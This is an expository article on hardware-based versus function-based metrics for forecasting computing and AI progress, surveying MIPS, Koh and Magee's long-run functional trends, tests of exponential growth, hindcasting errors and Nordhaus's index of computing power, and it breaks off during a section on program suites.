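# Function-based and hardware-based metrics for forecasting AI progress

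## What hardware-based and function-based metrics measure

Technology forecasting estimates when a technology will reach some level of ability, which requires tracking a quantity over time. For computers and artificial intelligence (AI), these quantities are either hardware-based or function-based metrics. A hardware-based metric measures the machinery or the resources it uses, such as the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits) on a chip or the number of arithmetic steps a processor can perform each second. A function-based metric, such as the number of sums added per second or problems solved, measures how much of a defined job a system does, whatever device or method it uses.

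Hardware is easy to count, and manufacturers publish the figures, but the count can lose its meaning when engineers change the design. Function-based metrics measure performance on a task, such as adding a column of figures, that is the same for a clerk, a relay machine or a microprocessor. However, someone has to define the task, test every machine on it and keep the records. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting technologies with neural networks, says that performance metrics measure progress directly but that long runs of performance data are hard to collect. Forecasters who lack this data often use proxies such as counts of publications and citations.

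### From transistors to economic value

Between a chip and its effect on the world there is a ladder of things to measure.

| Measure | Typical unit | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Transistors per chip | How fast the parts run and how well the design uses them |
| Peak operation rate | Operations per second in ideal conditions | Waits for memory, awkward programs |
| Delivered speed | Seconds to finish a standard program | Whether the program resembles the user's work |
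| Success on tasks | Share of problems solved | Whether the solutions matter to anyone |
| Economic value | Market price, hours of labour saved | How much of the value comes from the machine |

Metrics of components and peak rates are hardware-based. Metrics from delivered speed onward are function-based, because the task is fixed and any machine can attempt it.

One computer can have a higher peak speed than another but a lower delivered speed. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, compares the Intel i860 processor with a rival computer that used an R3000 processor. Intel announced the i860 in 1989 with a peak of 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. That was more than five times the R3000 machine's peak of about 16 million FLOP/s. But when both were available for testing in 1991, the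 R3000 machine ran the SPEC programs, a standard set for comparing processors, about 15% faster.

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, the computer designer Smith (1988) dismissed peak performance as useless for predicting performance on real programs and argued that the ultimate measure is the time a machine needs for a specified amount of computation. Even when times are measured, the method of averaging matters. In Smith's example, two programs contain 100 million operations each. One computer finishes them in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, while another takes 20 seconds for each. Averaging the speeds gives the first computer a tenfold lead, with 50.1 million operations per second against 5 million, even though it needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second needs 40. Smith also noticed that people ask which program a figure in seconds refers to, but don't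 ask this about a figure in operations per second.

Instructions per second is partly a hardware-based metric and partly a function-based one. An instruction is a single command in a processor's own code, and the amount of work it does varies between machines. In 1974 the computer scientist David Kuck objected that one instruction may be a simple indexing step on one machine and an entire vector product on another. Digital Equipment Corporation marketed the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer it released in 1977, as the equal of an IBM machine that ran a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS, and people took this to be the VAX's own instruction rate. In 1984 two of the company's engineers, Emer and Clark, attached a monitor to VAX-11/780s running ordinary shared workloads. *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* reports that the average instruction took 10.6 cycles of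 200 nanoseconds, which comes to about 470,000 instructions per second.

The label survived the correction. By then the industry was using "relative MIPS":

relative MIPS = (time on the reference computer ÷ time on the new computer) × rating of the reference computer

The VAX-11/780 was the reference computer, with a rating of 1 MIPS. A later model that executed 3 million instructions per second was rated at 6 MIPS because it ran six times as fast as the original. MIPS had come to mean speed on a particular program relative to the VAX-11/780, rather than a count of instructions, so it was a function-based unit even though its name still referred to hardware.

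Economic value, the highest-level metric, depends on the market as well as the machine. It is usually measured with the hedonic method, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and splits changes in its price into a part due to better quality and a part that is pure price change. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) lists among the method's weaknesses that differences in labour and material costs between countries make international comparisons unreliable. Value can also rise because of scarcity, with no change in the device.

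### Structure and function in older work on technology

Economists and engineers were arguing about this choice decades ago. They called measures of what a device consists of "structural" and measures of what it does "functional". Kenneth Knight, whose 1966 formula for rating computers is used in long-run indexes of computing power, compared the two in a 1985 paper, *A functional and structural measurement of technology*.

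A functional comparison of a new computer with an older one shows that an advance has taken place, but not what changed. To identify the changes, Knight used a structural description, as Coccia (2018) explains in *Measurement of the evolution of technology*. It followed a 1946 design by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, which set out the equipment a computer must have, the purpose of each device and how the devices interact. The new technology consists of the differences between a new machine's structure and that of its predecessors. However, Knight's method defines technological change in terms of improved performance, according to Coccia (2003) in *An Approach to the Measurement of Technological Change*, so a new part that did not make the computer better would presumably not count.

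Knight's method must also connect structure to function. If a computer's circuits run twice as fast, the central processor performs twice as many operations in the same time. A regression (a statistical fit) then relates cost to computing power, with a separate term for the technology available in each year.

The link between the two kinds of metric holds for the processor alone but is weaker for the whole machine. In Emer and Clark's measurements, the average instruction took 10.6 cycles, about 2.1 of which were spent waiting for memory. If the VAX's circuits had run twice as fast but those waits had stayed the same length, the machine would have completed only about 1.7 times as many instructions, and the figure would vary with the mix of programs. This may be part of why the approach did not spread. Coccia thinks the approach could suit most products but finds that attempts to isolate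 and value particular advances have had limited success.

*A theoretical approach to the construction of technological output indicators* (Saviotti and Metcalfe, 1984) describes a product by its technical features, the services it performs and the methods of its production. Separating features from services is useful because it lets researchers study the link between them, which may not be simple. In a mobile phone, for example, a few core components support many services, so a count of components would be a poor guide to what the phone can do.

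The economist Devendra Sahal worked with functional measures directly. One series that Coccia takes from Sahal's data is the electricity American steam plants produced per pound of coal between 1920 and 1970. This measure means the same thing whichever boiler, turbine or generator a plant uses.

### From a trend to a date

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, separate indicators, the quantities with data that one can extend into the future, from targets, the events one wants to predict. The commonest statistical technique for getting from one to the other is to extend a trend. Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, and such growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

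ln y = a + bt

In the equation ln y = a + bt, y is the metric, t is time in years, a sets the starting level and b is the growth rate. When y doubles, ln y rises by ln 2, about 0.693, so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / b. A metric with b = 0.35 doubles about every two years. The forecast date for reaching a threshold Y is t = (ln Y − a) / b.

An invented example shows how the choice of metric changes the answer. A haulage firm plans its routes by computer. In 2020 its machine performs 1 billion operations per second and produces 100 plans an hour, and both figures double every two years. The firm wants to know when a machine will produce 3,200 plans an hour. That is 32 times the 2020 output, or five doublings, so the answer is 2030, when the machine should perform 32 billion operations per second.

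In 2024, a new design halves the number of operations needed for each plan. It performs 4 billion operations per second, as the old trend implied, but produces 800 plans an hour instead of the 400 the trend implied. A forecaster who follows operations per second sees nothing unusual and still predicts that the threshold will be crossed in 2030. One who follows plans per hour sees that two doublings remain and, at two years each, predicts 2028. The hardware forecast is late because its threshold of 32 billion operations per second is based on the number of operations that each plan used to need.

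The function-based metric also has a problem here. Fitting a new line to the three observations of 100, 200 and 800 plans gives a doubling time of 16 months and a date in late 2026. Whether 2026 or 2028 is the better forecast depends on whether designers will keep finding savings of this kind, and three observations are too few to tell.

Forecasts also have to allow for error that grows the further ahead they reach. Coccia summarises two large tests of the method. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units produced so far, performed best, closely followed by a rule that assumes steady exponential improvement over time. The errors of both rules grew with the length of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2016) treated progress in 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady trend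 plus shocks whose effects carry forward. On this view, the date when a trend line crosses a threshold is the middle of a range of possible dates, and the range is wide for distant thresholds.

### Three tests for a metric

To be useful for decades, a metric needs a unit that means the same thing after the technology changes, a way to link its old and new versions, and a stable relation to the thing being forecast.

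Hardware units tend not to have a constant meaning. In *Performance Metric Properties*, a set of university lecture notes, Horký, Libič and Tůma (2010) say that a metric's units should mean the same thing everywhere, and give MIPS and millions of FLOP/s as units that don't. A functional unit can have the same problem if it includes part of the old technology. Electricity per pound of coal still works when a plant gets a new turbine, but not for a plant that burns gas, for which Sahal's data switch to electricity per cubic foot. Converting both fuels into heat would make the plants comparable. A functional metric has to define the job broadly enough to still apply when the method changes, which takes some foresight.

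Linking matters most for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top and the results no longer separate them. Someone then has to write a harder version, and unless the two versions share a scale, older scores can't be compared with newer ones. Linking puts both versions on one scale using anchors, which are systems tested on both versions or tasks included in both.

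*Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s*, a post on the software blog Shape of Code, combines four sets of ratings of early computers, including Knight's. The sets cover 1,111 different machines. Any two sets share roughly a fifth of their machines, so their ratings can be compared directly, and the paired ratings fall along straight lines on logarithmic scales. The post then fits a model in which the logarithm of each rating is the sum of a term for the computer, a term for the rating method and some noise. Removing the method term puts all the machines on one scale. The model assumes that the conversion factor between two methods is the same for slow and fast computers, and the results have no reliable error bounds. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a related idea to AI benchmarks.

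Anchors also become outdated. The VAX-11/780 was the standard reference computer of the 1980s, and working examples are now hard to find. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* points out that while these machines were still running, their owners had to decide whether to install new compilers, the programs that translate code for the processor. A new compiler makes the reference machine faster and shifts every rating that depends on it, but keeping the old one means comparing new computers against an obsolete setup.

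A metric can pass both of those tests and still be a poor guide to the target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore tracked several quantities at Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s, including the cost of a transistor and the speed of logic circuits, before it became clear that transistors per chip followed a neat curve. Such a curve is easy to extend, but its regularity is no evidence that it will track what computers can do. Chess was easier to forecast because programs and people were rated on the same scale, so there was no need to convert hardware into skill. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

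Few targets come with a scale like that. Publishing a metric can also change how it relates to the target, because manufacturers then have a reason to raise the score by any means available. Horký and colleagues give the example of Samsung devices that, in 2013, chose between faster and slower processor cores by checking which programs were running against a list that included benchmarks.

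## Koh and Magee's century of data on storing, moving and transforming information

In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build metrics around broad functions. They tracked how well any machine could store, move or transform information, in most cases from the nineteenth century onward, rather than following particular devices such as tape drives or telegraph cables. They argued that functional categories give steadier long-run trends than particular devices do. Their data support the claim that progress continues as devices come and go, but give much weaker support for a constant growth rate, which forecasters need.

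### Three operations and six metrics

Koh and Magee worked from a grid that sorts technologies by what they act on (matter, energy or information) and by what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control). A blast furnace transforms matter, an electrical grid transports energy and a book stores information. Their 2006 study covered technologies that transform, transport or store information. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), they extended the method to the same three operations on energy.

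Koh and Magee measured progress in storing, moving and transforming information with ratios, each a desired output divided by a scarce resource such as space, money or time. They didn't use total output, because anyone can store more data by buying more cabinets. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, calls these ratios functional performance metrics. For storage, they are the data held per unit of volume and per dollar. For transport, they are bandwidth, in kilobits per second, and bandwidth per kilometre of cable per dollar. For transformation, they are millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and MIPS per dollar. All dollar figures are adjusted for inflation.

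Each series covers several generations of devices. Storage goes from punch cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. Bandwidth goes from single-wire cable to coaxial and then optical cable. Transformation goes from mechanical calculators to computers made with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

A machine enters the series only if it beats every earlier one, so a cheap, slow computer from 1995 does not appear in the series for speed. The remaining points form an upper envelope, which shows the best performance possible at each date. This rule suits patchy archives because the historian only has to find the best machines of each period.

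### Growth through changes of device

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each metric, which assumes constant percentage growth. The table gives the six results for information and the nearest equivalents for energy, with 95% confidence margins.

| Operation | Information metric | Growth per year | Energy metric | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume, 1880–2004 | 20.8 ± 1.6% | Energy per litre, 1884–2004 | 3.7 ± 0.4% |
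| Storage | Data per dollar, 1920–2004 | 26.2 ± 3.1% | Energy per dollar, 1950–2005 | 3.1 ± 1.3% |
| Transport | Bandwidth, 1850–2004 | 18.9 ± 2.7% | Power times distance, 1889–2005 | 13.2 ± 2.2% |
| Transport | Bandwidth per kilometre per dollar, 1850–2004 | 19.1 ± 2.8% | Power times distance per dollar, 1889–2005 | 4.3 ± 2.2% |
| Transformation | Calculations per second, 1890–2004 | 36.8 ± 2.7% | Power per litre, 1881–2002 | 4.6 ± 0.3% |
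| Transformation | Calculations per second per dollar, 1890–2004 | 30.9 ± 2.5% | Power per dollar, 1896–2002 | 6.4 ± 2.2% |

Information technology improved by 19–37% a year and energy technology by 3–13%. At these rates, calculations per second doubled about every two years and bandwidth about every four. The energy a battery could hold per kilogram grew by 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years.

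New devices mostly took over without a visible jump in the trend for their category. For example, lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones in energy per kilogram from about 1980, and high-voltage direct current overtook alternating current in power transmission. Alternating current itself seems to have levelled off, which is the pattern Koh and Magee had in mind when they argued for tracking a function rather than a single technology.

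Power per dollar, for engines and motors, is the one clear exception among the 14 metrics in the two studies. It barely rose in the last 60 years of the series, although it grew by an average of 6.4% a year over the whole period. Koh and Magee suggest that engines had to meet new demands on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions. Meeting these demands raises cost without adding power, so the metric would not reflect those improvements.

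Koh and Magee explain exponential growth by the accumulation of knowledge. If every improvement builds on everything engineers already know, then the progress made in a year is proportional to the level already reached:

dy/dt = ky, so y = y₀e^(kt)

Here y is the metric, y₀ its starting level and k the growth rate. The equation yields a straight line on a logarithmic scale only while k is constant, and nothing in the argument about knowledge implies that it should be. To explain the gap between information and energy, Koh and Magee propose that information systems divide more easily into parts that engineers can improve separately. At high power, the parts of a machine interfere with one another through heat and losses, so changing one forces changes to the rest. They present this as a possible explanation and do not rule out others, such as differences in demand.

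The long series are also evidence about why Moore's law held. In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which he later changed to every two years. Some people think the forecast came true because the chip industry planned around it. Magee objects that Moore's law continued a functional trend that had already run through seven orders of magnitude, and that more than 40 other long-run series show exponential growth without a forecast to guide it. This is a good argument against planning as the cause of exponential growth in general, but planning could still have helped keep chips on their particular schedule.

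### Testing for a constant growth rate

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took the six information series and checked whether the straight lines were justified. They kept the records-only rule and removed one server from 2001 whose figures were wrong. The model behind the original fits is the usual trend line, ln y = a + bt, with its constants renamed α and β and a term ε for random noise:

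ln y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

The model assumes that the trend is straight and that the noise is independent from year to year. Nagy and colleagues examined the gaps between the data and the fitted lines and found that neither assumption held.

They therefore let the noise in nearby years be correlated, and replaced the straight line with a family of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The shape parameter λ (lambda) controls how the curve bends on a logarithmic scale. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential, e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster, or "superexponential", when λ is negative. Testing for a constant growth rate therefore means checking whether the data are consistent with λ = 0.

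The doubling time makes the meaning of λ easier to see. Differentiating ln y gives the growth rate at any moment, and from it the doubling time:

T(t) = (ln 2 / β) × (1 + λ(α + βt))

The doubling time changes linearly with time, with a slope of λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ. Suppose a hypothetical metric has a doubling time of 5 years in 1950 and λ is −0.05. Its doubling time shrinks by about 0.035 years each year. It falls to 3.3 years by 2000 and reaches zero in 2094, when the formula gives infinite performance.

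λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the constant exponential in each. Each fitted curve also reached infinity at some date, but these dates were too uncertain to be meaningful. If this family of curves describes the past correctly, growth must leave the curve before that date, because no machine can have infinite performance.

Other curves that bend upward might fit as well, so Koh and Magee tried two more. One is a pair of exponentials joined at a breakpoint, whose date is estimated from the data. The economist William Nordhaus had already placed such a break around the Second World War, using his own figures for computer speed. The other is the double exponential favoured by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

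Nagy and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The joined exponentials scored better than the λ curve in five of the six series, all but plain bandwidth, and the double exponential scored worse than the λ curve in four. These differences were too small to show which model was better. A separate test rejected the single exponential in favour of the joined exponentials in all six series.

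The rival curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterward. For example, the invented metric above grows about 5,000-fold from 2000 to 2040 if its doubling time stays at 3.3 years, and about 60,000-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking at the old pace. In a real case from Magee's slides, an S-shaped logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, whereas chips had about a billion by 2008.

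Nagy and colleagues doubt that the joined exponentials would forecast well despite their good scores, because a model that allows one unexplained change of trend gives no reason to rule out others. They also point out that they fitted all their curves to existing data, and how well a curve fits existing data is an unreliable guide to how well it will predict new data.

### Smooth levels and changing slopes

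Almost any series that climbs for a century will have a high R², the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for, so the values of 0.88 to 0.95 for Koh and Magee's six information series are weak evidence that growth was steady. For example, if a metric with no noise grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year for 50 years and then at 40% for another 50, a straight line through its logarithm has a slope of 25% a year and an R² of about 0.92, which is within Koh and Magee's range. A forecaster who extrapolated that line would project 25% growth from a point when the metric was growing at 40%.

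Something similar happened with wireless communication. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, applied the functional method to data from 1895 onward and found that throughput, the rate at which a link carries data, grew by about 5% a year until 1979 and by about 51% a year afterwards. The trend line became steeper in 1979 without a jump in throughput itself. They credit the change to cellular networks, which divide an area into small cells. A forecaster who used the single trend line through all the data, at 17.6% a year, would have overestimated growth before 1979 and underestimated it afterwards. They also describe a similar bend in the trend for energy transport, when electricity replaced belts, ropes and shafts in the late nineteenth century.

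One should expect a series of records to show bends without jumps. A new device usually starts out worse than the old one and enters the envelope only when it catches up, so the two perform equally at the changeover. To catch up, the new device must be improving faster, so the slope increases at that point. If every device improved at its own constant rate, the envelope would be a chain of ever steeper lines and would look superexponential even though no single device was. This may explain part of what Nagy and colleagues found, though improvement in real devices also slows as they age, which has the opposite effect.

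In Koh and Magee's energy data, the energy capacitors stored per kilogram grew by 14.8% a year, against 2.8% for batteries, but in 2005 capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much. If both rates continued, capacitors would overtake batteries after roughly 40 years. The trend for the whole category would then become five times steeper with no jump in level, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier records alone. Koh and Magee accept that no single growth rate describes a functional category in energy, where rival technologies improve at very different speeds.

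The records-only rule also hides setbacks, because the series can never fall and a setback appears only as a gap between two points. When records are far apart, a sudden leap looks the same as a steady climb. A mistaken entry that is too high also excludes any later genuine records below it. A record shows the best anyone achieved, perhaps in ideal conditions. Amaya and Magee used the highest performance possible under each wireless standard and warn that users could get much less.

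Progress is not always smooth. Grace (2020), of the research group AI Impacts, reports ten events that each added more to some technological metric than a century of progress on the earlier trend would have. Her group mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the count doesn't measure how common jumps are. Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve one expects. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876, each equal to at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend, if the normal trend is linear or exponential. It made none if the trend is a suitable hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

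### Where the category ends and what the unit means

Researchers still have to choose which methods to include in a functional category, even though it is supposed to admit any method. Koh and Magee's grid lists books as a way to store information, and they note that mechanical and electronic storage became cheaper than printing the same amount of information on paper only around 1990. If the series for data per dollar had included paper, the trend would have followed the cost of printing for most of the century. The growth of 26.2% a year would have described machines that, until about 1990, stored less data per dollar than paper.

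The energy series leave out fuel for a similar reason. Koh and Magee say that hydrocarbons are clearly superior to all the storage devices they studied, so if fuel were included, something like petrol would hold the record for energy per kilogram, and the record would hardly change over time. Leaving out paper and fuel is sensible for measuring how fast machines are improving, but it means that the function's growth rate depends partly on a judgement about which technologies to include.

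Some of the units are more consistent over time than others. A bit is the same amount of data on a punch card and on an optical disk, so data per unit of volume is a sound measure over long periods, although better compression can fit more films or pages into the same number of bits. The amount of work an instruction does varies between machines, as the VAX's MIPS rating showed. The transformation series also starts with mechanical calculators, which do not execute instructions in the modern sense, so someone has to decide how many instructions an addition on one counts as.

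MIPS also doesn't capture savings in the number of steps, such as those in the haulage firm's route planning. So although the transformation metric is independent of the device and applies to both gears and transistors, it counts operations rather than finished jobs. It is the most hardware-like of Koh and Magee's measures and the closest to what AI forecasters usually want to know about.

### How well such trends forecast

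Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, extended the evidence to 28 areas of technology and found an R² above 0.7 for exponential growth in every one. They note that the exponential fit is imperfect even where R² exceeds 0.9, and they treat it as a foundation for more complex models. In a 2014 working-paper version, Magee and colleagues conclude that growth over time describes long-term change better when the data come from various designs, while curves based on production experience may suit a single design made in one factory. These findings support the functional approach to long series, but like the 2006 study they measure fit to known data, and a curve that fits the past may still forecast badly.

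Forecast errors come from hindcasting, in which the researcher stands at a past date, uses only the data from before it and compares the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this 6,391 times with their 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent annual changes in cost each time. In the simplest version of their random walk, where the shocks are independent of one another, the expected error is:

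expected squared error = K² × ((m − 1) / (m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the logarithm of cost. K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and τ (tau) is the number of years ahead. The term τ reflects how shocks accumulate over time. The term τ²/m reflects the error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect on forecasts further ahead and a smaller one when more data is used. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate.

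The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts. Shocks tended to persist, so an unusually good year was often followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly all forecast horizons. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, where the data are thinner. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest that Farmer and Lafond could test properly.

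When prices fall fast, a forecast can be fairly accurate about when a price will be reached but very inaccurate about the price in a given year. In their data, transistor prices fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24 in the logarithm. With the full 38 years of data, the adjusted formula gives a ten-year forecast of a price about 150 times lower, with a 95% range from about 15 to about 1,500 times lower. Because prices fall so fast, a typical error (one standard deviation) equals only 2.3 years of progress. For solar panels, with a slower trend of 10% a year and shocks of 0.15, the typical error after ten years is a smaller multiple of the price but equals about 7 years of progress.

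These results make trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. However, many of the cost series use units whose meaning changes, such as the price of a television set, which stayed the unit even as televisions got much better. Farmer and Lafond expect that constant units would improve the forecasts. Their series also follow particular products, such as transistors, memory chips and hard disks. The results therefore show that exponential trends have some predictive power, but do not test Koh and Magee's claim that progress is steadier in a broad category than in the devices within it.

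Forecasting from time alone has a practical advantage over Wright's law because it doesn't require a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used the same hindcasting method for Wright's law and had to assume that future production was known. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two rules hard to tell apart in past data. The two rules would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or collapsed.

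Data from after Koh and Magee's series ends provide a small test of the distinction between functional and hardware metrics. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post co-written by Lila Rieber, added newer computers to their series for MIPS per dollar, a functional metric, and found that it was still growing exponentially. Processor clock speed, a hardware metric, had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and chipmakers had turned to putting several cores on one chip. Exponential growth lasted longer in the functional metric, as the 2006 study would suggest.

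Storage did worse. The capacity of a memory chip had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but between 2006 and 2010 it only doubled. Hard disks had become steadily cheaper per gigabyte for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a time and then stayed fairly flat. Data per dollar is one of Koh and Magee's six metrics, but a series that included only record values would have shown the price rise only as a long gap before the next point.

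Most technologies have no long-run series of performance data. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, count reliable performance measures for just over 30 areas, which cover less than 15% of US patents. They write that in some large fields, including software, researchers have rarely if ever made the long-run measurements needed to calculate a growth rate.

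## William Nordhaus's index of computing power since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the computing performance of 253 devices on one scale, from a clerk with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Koh and Magee's series for the same function used instructions per second for every machine, but Nordhaus changed the tasks as computers took on new kinds of work, so he had to join several measures together.

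### The ideal index

Nordhaus's ideal index would follow a changing list of tasks, such as addition, flight simulation and DNA sequencing, and the price of each. It would weight the tasks by their economic importance. One formula he suggests is the Törnqvist index, which uses shares of spending as weights:

change in ln(index) = sum over all tasks of [average spending share × change in ln(price of task)]

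Suppose addition accounts for 80% of spending on computing in one year and 60% in the next, and simulation accounts for the rest. Their average shares are 70% and 30%. If the price of addition falls by 10% and that of simulation by 40%, both as continuous rates, the index falls by 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19%. The next year's calculation uses newer shares, so chaining the yearly changes gives an index whose weights change with how people use computers.

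There is almost no information on how much computing went to each application in the past, or what each was worth to its users, so Nordhaus measured how many times a machine could perform a given bundle of computations in a given time, with a different bundle for each era. The index leaves out the costs and benefits of software, networks and other things that make a computer useful.

### Addition time

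The scale sets manual calculation equal to one. A person has roughly one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War were built for addition, so Nordhaus could compare them by how long they took to add numbers of the same length. In a 1909 publication, the calculator maker Burroughs compared a clerk adding a long column of figures by hand with the same clerk using its machine. The job took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half by machine, so the machine was six times as fast.

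The speed of such devices depends heavily on the operator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120. The champion's time would make an abacus about four and a half times as fast as manual calculation. But the Japanese licensing exams of the 1950s suggest that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster than manual calculation. Nordhaus tried a version of the arithmometer, a nineteenth-century calculator, and gave up after an hour without completing one addition.

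Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the data for 12 of them reasonably reliable. Where a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

### Moravec's formula

Addition time leaves out multiplication, memory and the size of the numbers a machine can handle. To include these, Nordhaus used a formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec that treats computing as the production of information. Moravec gave an early version of this idea in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). A rock does little computing because its next state is easy to predict, whereas a computer can move to any of a huge number of states. If N next states are equally likely, the move to one of them carries log₂ N bits of information. Dividing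 this by the time the move takes gives the machine's computing power.

Moravec's example was the PDP-10, a computer popular with AI researchers. In a microsecond it could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond (27 million bits per second). He reduced this to about 8.5 million bits per second, mainly because different sequences of instructions can have the same outcome.

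The version that Nordhaus used needs only a few facts about each machine:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The index divides the estimated information in each operation by the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The information estimate includes word length, the number of bits the machine handles as a unit, because an operation on longer numbers does more work. It also includes the logarithm of memory size, because doubling the number of memory locations adds only one bit to the information needed to pick one.

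Nordhaus applied the formula to a test on a Dell computer with a 1.7 GHz processor. It took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications, or 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for each addition and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each multiplication. The average times are:

- by hand: (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1 seconds
- by computer: (7 × 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 6 × 10⁻¹⁰) ÷ 8 = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds

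Based on operation times alone, the computer is about 46 billion times as fast as a person. Nordhaus's full formula gives 470 billion, so memory and word length contribute another factor of about ten. Memory has a small effect because the formula uses its logarithm. A machine with 2²⁰ memory locations and 32-bit words has a numerator of 6 + 20 + 16 = 42. Multiplying its memory by a thousand raises this to 52, an increase of about a quarter.

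### Knight's formula

Moravec's formula assumes a mix of additions and multiplications and leaves out everything else a computer does. In 1966 Kenneth Knight, in *Changes in Computer Performance*, rated 225 computers with a formula based on records of real programs:

P = 10¹² × [(L − 7) × T × W ÷ (32,000 × 29)]ᵖ ÷ (t_c + t_io)

P is the number of operations per second. The time t_c is how many microseconds the processor takes to perform a million operations, and t_io is how long it is then idle waiting for input or output. L is the word length in bits, T is the number of words in memory, and W adjusts for machines with variable word lengths. The expression in square brackets equals 1 for an ordinary machine with 32,000 words of 36 bits. The exponent p is 1/2 for scientific work and about 1/3 for commercial work, so quadrupling the memory doubles the scientific rating but raises the commercial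 one by about 60%. Nordhaus's 2007 summary of the formula omits the exponent.

Counting idle time was new, and it matters for jobs such as payroll that read and write a lot of data. Knight also replaced the assumed mix of operations with one measured from about 15 million operations in more than 100 scientific problems and over a million in nine commercial programs. Branches, shifts and other logical steps made up 72% of the scientific operations and 74% of the commercial ones. He found no way to measure the effect of memory, so he based that part of the formula on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other experts.

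Knight's two ratings show how much the choice of tasks matters. On scientific work, the IBM 7090, a large scientific computer, performed 97,350 operations per second, 196 times as many as the smaller IBM 1401 with magnetic tape, which performed 497. On commercial work, it was only 28 times as fast. Combining the two ratings into one index therefore requires data on how much of each kind of work people did.

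Both formulas estimate what a computer can do from a description of its parts. Nordhaus's index is meant to be function-based, but for machines of the 1940s to the 1960s it relies largely on hardware specifications, which a model converts into performance. Knight's own analysis may also contain a mistake. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* repeated his test of how performance rises with cost, using his published figures. Its result was close to his for commercial work but not for scientific work, where it found that performance rose with cost to the power of 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92.

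### Program suites and the links between measures

The next measure was instructions per second. The most careful studies weighted each type of instruction by how often it appeared in the records of computer centres. Nordhaus thinks this was probably the only time anyone came close to the ideal index.

For later machines, Nordhaus used suites of programs, such as SPEC, whose publisher replaces the programs every few years. The 2000 edition had 26 programs, including a chess game, a word processor and a simulated car crash. Each program has equal weight, however rarely people run programs like it.

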